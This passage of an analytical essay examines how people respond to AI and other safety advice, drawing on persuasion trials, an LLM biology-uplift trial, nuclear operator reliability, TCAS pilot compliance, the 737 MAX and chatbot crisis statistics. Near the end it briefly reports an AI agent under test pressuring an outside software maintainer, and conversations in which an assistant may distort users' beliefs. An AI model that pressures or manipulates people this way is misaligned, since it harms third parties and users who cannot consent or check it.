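With ChatGPT, people's overall accuracy did not change, but they became more cautious. They recognised more emergencies, though this change was not statistically significant, and fewer of the cases that needed no professional care. An analyst whose specification concerns missed emergencies would interpret this differently from one worried about crowded surgeries, so overall accuracy is of little use to either.

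The emergency figures also offer limited reassurance because they may rest on few judgements. The percentages would fit 22 judgements in each group, with 20 correct after using ChatGPT. If those counts are right, people could still miss anywhere from about 1 to 29 per cent of emergencies after using it.

The trial's most useful results for a response model are those on how people combined the advice with what they already thought. When participants were wrong and Ada gave them correct advice, they switched to the right answer in 63 of 170 cases, or 37 per cent. When they were right and Ada gave them incorrect advice, they stayed right in 21 of 29 cases, or 72 per cent. Assuming the cases are independent, the 95 per cent ranges are roughly 30 to 44 per cent and 54 to 85 per cent, respectively.

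Those rates count against any action bound that assumes people follow advice. In the worst-case analysis, M2 ("One now, at most four in 24 hours") passed only if the adult followed it or misread the number by a factor of two. In this trial, 107 of the 170 responses to correct advice that contradicted the participant's own view were still wrong. A bound that left such people out would exclude most of those who needed the advice. The same stubbornness also protected people from bad advice, so training readers to follow advice would help only where the advice is good.

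A rough calculation shows how much of an adviser's accuracy can get lost on the way. Suppose the adviser is right in 70 per cent of cases, readers start out right in 54 per cent, and the two are independent. If everyone obeyed, readers would end up right 70 per cent of the time. With the rates for Ada, and assuming that nobody abandons a correct view that the adviser confirms, the figure is

0.54 × 0.70 + 0.54 × 0.30 × 0.72 + 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.37 ≈ 0.61.

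Readers gain 7 of the possible 16 points. A better model would raise the 0.70 but would not necessarily change the 0.37, which reflects how people treat advice. The trial also recorded only appraisals, and someone who correctly decides that a case needs a doctor may still not go to one.

### How far a conversation can move people

Other experiments have measured how much an AI can change people's minds when instructed to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults rate their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talk to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rate it again. Participants moved by 9.4 points on average compared with people who had no such conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would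 have moved them by 15.9 points. Among people who initially disagreed with the statement, the figures were 15.2 and 26.5 points.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 per cent. A response model fitted to single messages such as M2 could therefore understate the effect of a longer exchange on the same subject.

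Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people who had strong reasons to do well. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen laypeople, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters reached 9.7 after about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

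These averages are fairly precise. For example, the AI's lead over the debaters was 4.6 points, with a 95 per cent range of 3.1 to 6.1. It is harder to tell how much readers differ. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that 13 people in a hundred moved from one end of the scale to the other and the rest didn't move. No experiment can separate such cases completely, because each person either has the conversation or doesn't. The second case looks unlikely here, since 48 per cent of those who began as opponents of a policy and talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human. The AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, and in those 45 it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points.

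A response model has to predict people's actions, and their opinions are an uncertain guide. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. The last of the 2026 experiments therefore measured an action by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, participants gave an average of 21.3 pence more after talking to an AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to professional canvassers. The money was real, though £1 is a small stake.

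Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their 2026 study after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (range 0.4 to 3.3). They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new decision about donating. A response model for political opinions should include this decay and how often people talk to the assistant, since nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The decay matters little in the case of the tablets, because the adult acts within 24 hours.

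### An old action bound and a more persuasive model

Physical limits, such as the number of tablets in the packet, hold however persuasive the assistant is. Most bounds on people's behavior come instead from observing that readers of certain messages did not do certain things. Those bounds may not hold for a more persuasive assistant, because it sends different messages.

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they believed to be of equal size. The older version moved opinions by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8. Suppose that people's willingness to do something dangerous follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, that they do it if their willingness exceeds 95, and that persuasion shifts willingness as much as it shifts opinions. These numbers and the assumption about willingness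 are invented for illustration. Without any persuasion, 1.3 people in a thousand would act. With the older version's shift, 7.6 would, and with the newer version's, 13.4. A specification that allowed at most one person in a hundred to act would therefore hold for the older version of GPT-4o and fail for the newer one.

The guarantee in Theorem 1 holds for a new language model only if readers still stay within the bound, so a developer who derived the bound from tests with the old model would have to repeat those tests with the new one.

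The 2025 figure of 9.4 points is an average over models of very different sizes and eight styles of persuasion. The 2026 figure of 13 comes only from leading commercial models, all using the style that had worked best. That style alone already produced 10.6 points in 2025, so the difference between 9.4 and 13 is not a measure of progress. Still, an analyst who had set a limit just above the 2025 average would have had to revise it.

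Making an AI's replies shorter and slower may reduce their effect. In the 2026 study, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to about 55 words and delayed them by 92 seconds, close to the debaters' length and speed, the effect fell by 4.2 points and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. These replies still moved people by nearly ten points. It is easy to prove that an AI obeys a cap on length, and here a cap would reduce the effect that the response model has to allow for, at least on average. However, the experiment changed length and speed together, so it does not show whether a cap on length alone would be enough.

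The likely reason is that short messages contain fewer claims. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across 13 experimental conditions this number accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in average effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false, so a response model should not rely on readers filtering out errors.

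### Novices in a laboratory

An adviser's effect can be much harder to detect when people must carry out instructions by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. One group could use the internet and leading language models, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups worked on laboratory tasks for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

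The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed it, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with language models reducing the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

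Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the true factor is above 1 was about 85 per cent. Participants with language models were also ahead on partial progress, at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial therefore supports a modest benefit, but an analyst who needed an upper limit would have to use 2.62, almost twice the best estimate.

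The trial was careful. An independent statistician randomly assigned people to groups, the staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in, and the researchers registered their main analysis in advance. The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 425 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent, and eight weeks of laboratory time for each person would be expensive.

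The researchers had expected much higher success rates. They planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent would succeed without language models and 40.4 per cent with them. In a companion survey, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, predicted 12.0 and 27.0 per cent. Their forecast for the group with language models was about five times the observed rate. A safety case built on that forecast would have erred on the side of caution, but only by luck, because the forecasters could also have underestimated the rate.

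The trial also suggests that people don't always trust an assistant more the longer they use it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had language models came to think the models helped them less, while participants without them came to think the models would have helped more. People who used the models more heavily did no better on the one task with enough successes to check.

The trial used models from mid-2025, with two newer ones added while it was running, and developers have since replaced them. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because models and users improve and extra software could make the same models more useful.

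### Predicting the errors of nuclear operators

For decades, nuclear engineers have used human reliability analysis (HRA) to estimate the probability that operators will fail to take a necessary action after a fault. They include this probability in risk assessments for power stations.

In SPAR-H, one of the simpler methods, the analyst starts from a base probability of error and multiplies it by a number for each circumstance that makes the task harder or easier. With invented values, a base of 0.01, a factor of 5 for misleading instruments and a factor of 2 for stress give 0.1. In ASEP, the analyst divides the available time between diagnosis and action, then reads the probability of a failed diagnosis from a curve based on the diagnosis time. ATHEANA and MERMOS start with detailed stories of how a crew could go wrong, and experts then judge how probable each story is.

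In *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its partners compared such predictions with what crews did. Fourteen crews of licensed operators handled simple and complex versions of two kinds of emergency in a full-scale simulator at Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions. The analysts did not know how the crews had performed, and the staff who scored the crews did not know the predictions.

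The predicted failure probabilities disagreed widely, although every team had the same detailed description of the two emergency scenarios. Even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest values for each action, the rest differed by a factor of up to a hundred for a ruptured steam generator tube and about ten for a loss of feedwater.

Many methods also gave too low a probability for the hardest actions. The table shows these actions, along with an easier version of the last one.

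| Action | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Notice a leaking valve within five minutes of closing it | 7 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry, with two of three level readings faulty | 7 of 10 |
| Identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator in time, with no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| The same, with radiation readings | 1 of 14 |

The last two rows concern the same action, but a steam-line break and the loss of one kind of reading raised the number of failures from one to seven. If trained crews with written procedures are this sensitive to circumstances, an analyst should hesitate to assume a single probability that members of the public will misread M2.

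The study suggests why the predictions were wrong. Some analysts assumed that a crew that had opened the right emergency procedure would follow it to the right result. But the procedures did not cover the complex scenarios in enough detail, so crews had to use their own judgement, and they acted differently from one another. In the leaking valve scenario, the next steps of the procedure drew the crews' attention elsewhere. Other analysts described the right difficulties but gave probabilities that did not reflect them.

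Most teams also erred in the other direction, by assuming that a crew that had failed once would be likely to fail again. All seven crews that started emergency cooling too late to stop the steam generators running dry still started it before the core was damaged, after new information had reached them. This is a point in favour of an assistant that keeps the conversation going, because a reader who has made a mistake may notice it when something prompts a second look.

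No method was consistently cautious or consistently optimistic. The NRC concludes that regulators should not treat any of them as a safe upper estimate, though they often had. Similarly, an analyst building a response model cannot obtain a bound just by choosing a method known for pessimism. Taking the highest of several predictions for each action, in the manner of Bengio and colleagues' committee, would be more cautious, but it gives a bound only if at least one prediction is high enough.

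The analysts predicted how crews would fail better than how often they would fail. Methods that looked for ways crews could fail often produced accounts that matched what the crews did, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. These methods are therefore better suited to listing the possible reactions that an action bound needs than to setting probabilities.

The simulator could properly test only the predictions for difficult actions. If none of 14 crews fails, the 90 per cent range for the true failure probability runs from about 0.0001 to 0.13, so predictions that differ by a factor of a thousand can both be consistent with the result. The NRC later ran a study in a US plant's simulator, aiming to address limitations of the first study, and its findings were largely the same.

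### The worst response, rare readers and untested replies

If nobody in a trial reacts in a certain way, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of that reaction is below about 3 divided by the number of participants. That limit is 2 per cent for the 153 laboratory novices, about one in 2,300 for the 6,923 people in the 2026 persuasion study, and about one in 26,000 for the 76,977 people in the 2025 experiments. The last figure would be low enough for many specifications, but those participants discussed 707 issues, with about 109 people per issue, and the limit for a single issue is nearly 3 per cent. To use the lower limit, the analyst has to assume that the issue doesn't affect how people react. The limit is always above zero, so no trial can justify excluding a reaction from a worst-case proof as impossible.

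The calculation also assumes that the participants resemble the readers. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people who had chosen to take part in online studies, and excluded those who failed a check that they were engaging with the task. Excluding them is good practice for measuring persuasion, but an assistant's readers include people who skim. Someone in despair is even less likely to appear in a trial about tablets, because an ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers send M1 to people who might be suicidal. If one reader in a thousand is in that position and recruitment leaves them all out, even a trial with a million participants will miss them.

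Trials also measure only the effects of the replies that participants received. In one of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect from about 6 points to about 9. The same language model could have written any of those replies without the selection step, but a trial of its ordinary output would have understated the effect of the selected replies by about a third. A developer who optimises an assistant for anything that depends on readers' reactions changes which replies readers see in the same way.

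Test results for a fixed menu of replies would stay relevant as long as the menu and the readers stayed the same. But with free text, each new model or selection rule produces replies that no participant has seen. By the time a trial has followed people for ten months, as part of the 2026 study did, the model it tested is at least ten months old.

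## Records from use: pilots, chatbots and people outside the conversation

Records of use come from deployed systems and include people whom trials leave out. The best such records concern collision-avoidance advisories, because the designers wrote down how they expected pilots to respond, and radar shows what each aircraft did.

### How pilots respond to collision advisories

TCAS, the older collision-avoidance system, assumes that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of *g*, as in the proof about ACAS X. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, compared this assumption with eight months of radar recordings from around Boston. After an advisory to climb, 13 per cent of pilots responded as assumed, 63 per cent moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24 per cent moved in the opposite direction.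 *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) still describes TCAS as assuming a five-second delay and a constant acceleration.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) wrote *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* for Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation. They examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace and scored pilots' responses in two ways, eight seconds after the first advisory.

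| Response | Strict scoring | Scoring that allows for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| As required | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Stronger than required | 5% | 4% |

Most of the apparent disobedience comes from the scoring. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues an advisory to level off. The pilot waits the permitted 5 seconds, then slows the climb at a quarter of *g*, which reduces the climb rate by about 480 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Strict scoring can count this as a response in the opposite direction, although the pilot responded exactly as the designers assumed.

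Michalski and Drozdowski think the strict method may overcount opposite responses, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends the other method. IFATCA, the controllers' federation, repeated the strict method's figures in its notice *TCAS Needs Your Help!* and called the trend alarming. An analyst who wants to know how often people leave an action bound has to define what counts as leaving it, since the choice of definition changes the compliance rate here by 17 points.

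Compliance was highest for advisories to level off. Even under the more generous scoring, which closely resembles the bound in the ACAS X proof, pilots met or exceeded the requirement in only 94 (35 per cent) of 270 first advisories to climb or descend. About two thirds of these responses were therefore outside the bound, twice the share implied by the probabilistic pilot model with its average delay of 5 seconds.

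That model also gets the distribution of response times wrong. It gives pilots a 1/6 chance of responding each second, so about half of those still inactive after 8 seconds should have begun to respond by 12 seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski's figures include 41 pilots who had not responded to an advisory to climb or descend after 8 seconds and whose advisory was still on display at 12. The model predicts that about 21 of them would have started to comply, but only one had. Some pilots may have responded and cleared the conflict before the 12-second check, and the radar could miss a response that had only just begun. Still, most of these pilots seem to have decided not to respond rather than to have been slow, and the simulations of ACAS X's logic don't include such pilots.

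Pilots often have a reason for not following an advisory. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports that pilots in a survey of 3,800 did not follow 15 per cent of advisories, mainly because they could see the other aircraft. Londner and Moss cite an analysis that found about half of US advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated in altitude. However, in the European radar data, pilots also ignored advisories at high altitudes, where they are less likely to see the other aircraft in time.

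Ignoring an advisory can also be dangerous. Among the closest European encounters, 17 pilots who did not respond to an advisory to climb passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 297 feet, and one gap was 24 feet. The two who complied averaged 625 feet. Two cases are weak evidence, but the results for advisories to descend show the same pattern.

The "safeable" part of the proof relies on pilots obeying a later advisory if the first is not enough. But in 18 of the 29 cases in which a second advisory called for a climb or descent, the pilot responded too weakly or in the opposite direction. This count uses the strict scoring, so the true number may be lower. The results don't support the ACAS X specification's assumption that pilots respond faster to strengthened advisories.

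### The Boeing 737 MAX

The case for certifying the Boeing 737 MAX included a wrong assumption about pilots. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. A false reading from one sensor could activate it, and did so on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

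Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it shouldn't. According to the US accident investigation board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted stabiliser movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the force on the control column and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure that includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

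Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, in a test that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the same false reading that activated MCAS also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

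The Lion Air crew countered the nose-down movement more than 20 times in six minutes without switching off the motor, and did not fully counter the last few. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They switched the motor off, turned it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched it off too, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest the motor was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

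Boeing's original error was mainly to omit a situation, rather than to get a probability wrong. It had tested how pilots respond to a moving stabiliser, then applied the result to pilots who also faced a shaking column and contradictory instruments. The omission made the action bound wrong, because "the pilot will take immediate action" excludes the delay and confusion that occurred. If 300 pilots had passed the same simulator test, Boeing could have been 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent would fail when only the stabiliser moved, but the faulty sensor would never produce that situation without the shaking column and contradictory instruments.

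Tests of written advice can go wrong in the same way. The fault that triggered MCAS also made it harder for the crew to respond, and the illness that makes someone ask about tablets may make it harder to read the answer. A trial of M2 ("One now, at most four in 24 hours") on healthy volunteers would leave out both this difficulty and the relative who says that six is fine.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require that Boeing consider how every alert that could accompany such a failure affects pilots' responses, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also asked the FAA to require the same of manufacturers of other large US aircraft, notify foreign regulators, and develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. The last two recommendations concern cockpit systems that show pilots which action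 to take first.

In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that nobody had a method for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but certification did not require them.

### What chatbot developers count

Nothing comparable to radar tracks what people do after reading a chatbot's reply. The nearest equivalent is the developer's count of conversations. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent have conversations with possible signs of psychosis or mania. In September 2026, OpenAI put its weekly users at about 1.2 billion. If the shares have not changed, they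 correspond to about 1.8 million and 840,000 people a week.

These figures are evidence against using an action bound that excludes people who knowingly harm themselves. If the specification allows harm to one reader in a thousand, more people show signs of suicidal planning than it allows to be harmed. Most of these people will not attempt suicide in that week, but the analyst can't treat them as too rare to matter.

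Small rates are also sensitive to counting errors. Suppose the true share is 0.05 per cent, and the software that looks for signs of crisis finds 90 per cent of these users but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would then report about 0.145 per cent, nearly three times the true share.

A count also does not show whether the assistant made anyone worse. Suppose that, of a million adults, 1,000 are in crisis this week whatever they read. Of these, 600 write to an assistant, as do 200,000 of the other adults. The crisis rate is then 0.3 per cent among users and 0.05 per cent among everyone else, even though the assistant caused no crises. The same figures could also arise if the assistant had worsened some of the 600 crises or prompted other people to stop writing. To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to randomly assign different replies to similar people and find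 out what happened to them afterwards, mostly outside the conversation.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) looked for less obvious effects by using automated classifiers on about 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, to find ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The potential for distorted beliefs was severe in about 1 conversation in 1,300, and the potential for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. At the first rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. These rates are for potential distortion, since a transcript seldom shows whether the user went on to act.

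Users tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others. A developer who used satisfaction as a sign of safety would therefore misjudge the conversations that matter most, and training the assistant on those ratings might make such conversations more common.

### Recipients who are not users

All these counts cover users and their conversations. They omit people who receive a forwarded reply, just as a count of TCAS advisories omits the pilot of the other aircraft. In 912 of the 1,084 European encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, and the people in the other aircraft also depended on it.

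The 2002 collision over Überlingen shows how one person's response can decide what happens to another. A controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend. Before he had finished, TCAS told them to climb and told the crew of a DHL cargo aircraft to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Someone who modelled only the DHL crew's response, and assumed that the Russian crew would also obey TCAS, would have proved the advice safe.

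TCAS made that assumption during the encounter itself. It can reverse its advice if the situation gets worse, but it assessed this by projecting the climb it had advised. The projection showed enough separation until the last few seconds, although the Russian aircraft was descending. The system had the measurements that contradicted its response model but did not use them for this decision.

A person affected by an AI agent may not even know that there is a conversation. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had put pressure on the maintainer of an outside piece of software, who refused. A response model of the agent's users would not have included the maintainer, so no guarantee based on it would have ensured the refusal. The maintainer also had not agreed to any of the operational assumptions, whereas an airline can at least train its pilots to meet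 them.

### Drift, and what monitoring can detect in time

An accurate record describes people as they were when someone made it. If drivers grow more aggressive around automated cars, as Dalrymple and colleagues warned, or readers stop checking an assistant's answers against the packet, a system that was safe in its first month may be dangerous by its twelfth, even if the system itself hasn't changed. A prediction about readers can also change their behavior.

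Aviation has good measurements of pilots' responses but few cases. Michalski and Drozdowski's overall result under the more generous scoring rests on 894 advisories. With samples of that size in two successive years, a fall in compliance from 55 to 50 per cent would be only just large enough to distinguish from chance. Second advisories to climb or descend numbered only 29, so even a fall of 20 points in compliance with them could go unnoticed. A change of scoring method can also look like drift. If Eurocontrol had used the strict scoring one year and the more generous scoring the next, compliance would have seemed to rise from 38 to 55 per cent.

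A chatbot developer, by contrast, can detect a small change but may not be able to explain it. With 1.2 billion users, a rise from 0.150 to 0.151 per cent means 12,000 more people, about nine times the variation expected by chance. The developer would notice the rise within a week, but the cause could be a change in the users, the model or the software that does the counting. Anthropic found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and could not determine why.

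Near misses help because they are more frequent than accidents. After Überlingen, researchers identified ten European events, including the collision itself, in which a pilot flew opposite to an advisory, TCAS did not reverse the advisory, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. Eurocontrol estimated that such situations occurred more than fifty times a year and would lead to a collision about once every four years. That is some 200 situations for each collision, enough to reveal the problem long before a second accident, but the monitoring began only after the first.

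A near miss also helps only if somebody recognises it. After the Lion Air flight that landed safely, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The aircraft took off again with the same fault and crashed. Within about ten days, the FAA had told pilots what a false sensor reading could do and instructed them to leave the motor switched off. By the time of the Ethiopian crash four months later, monitoring had detected the problem, but the remedy was another message to pilots, and it again depended on how they responded.

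Monitoring within a single encounter has to work much faster. Researchers funded by Eurocontrol proposed that TCAS should check whether an aircraft was moving as advised and, if not, base its projection on the aircraft's actual vertical speed. They also proposed letting TCAS reverse its advice when the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically. Together, the two changes would have reversed the advisories at Überlingen. Radar and instruments measured both aircraft throughout the roughly 35 seconds between the first advisories and the collision, whereas a chatbot has no such measurements of an adult with a packet of tablets.
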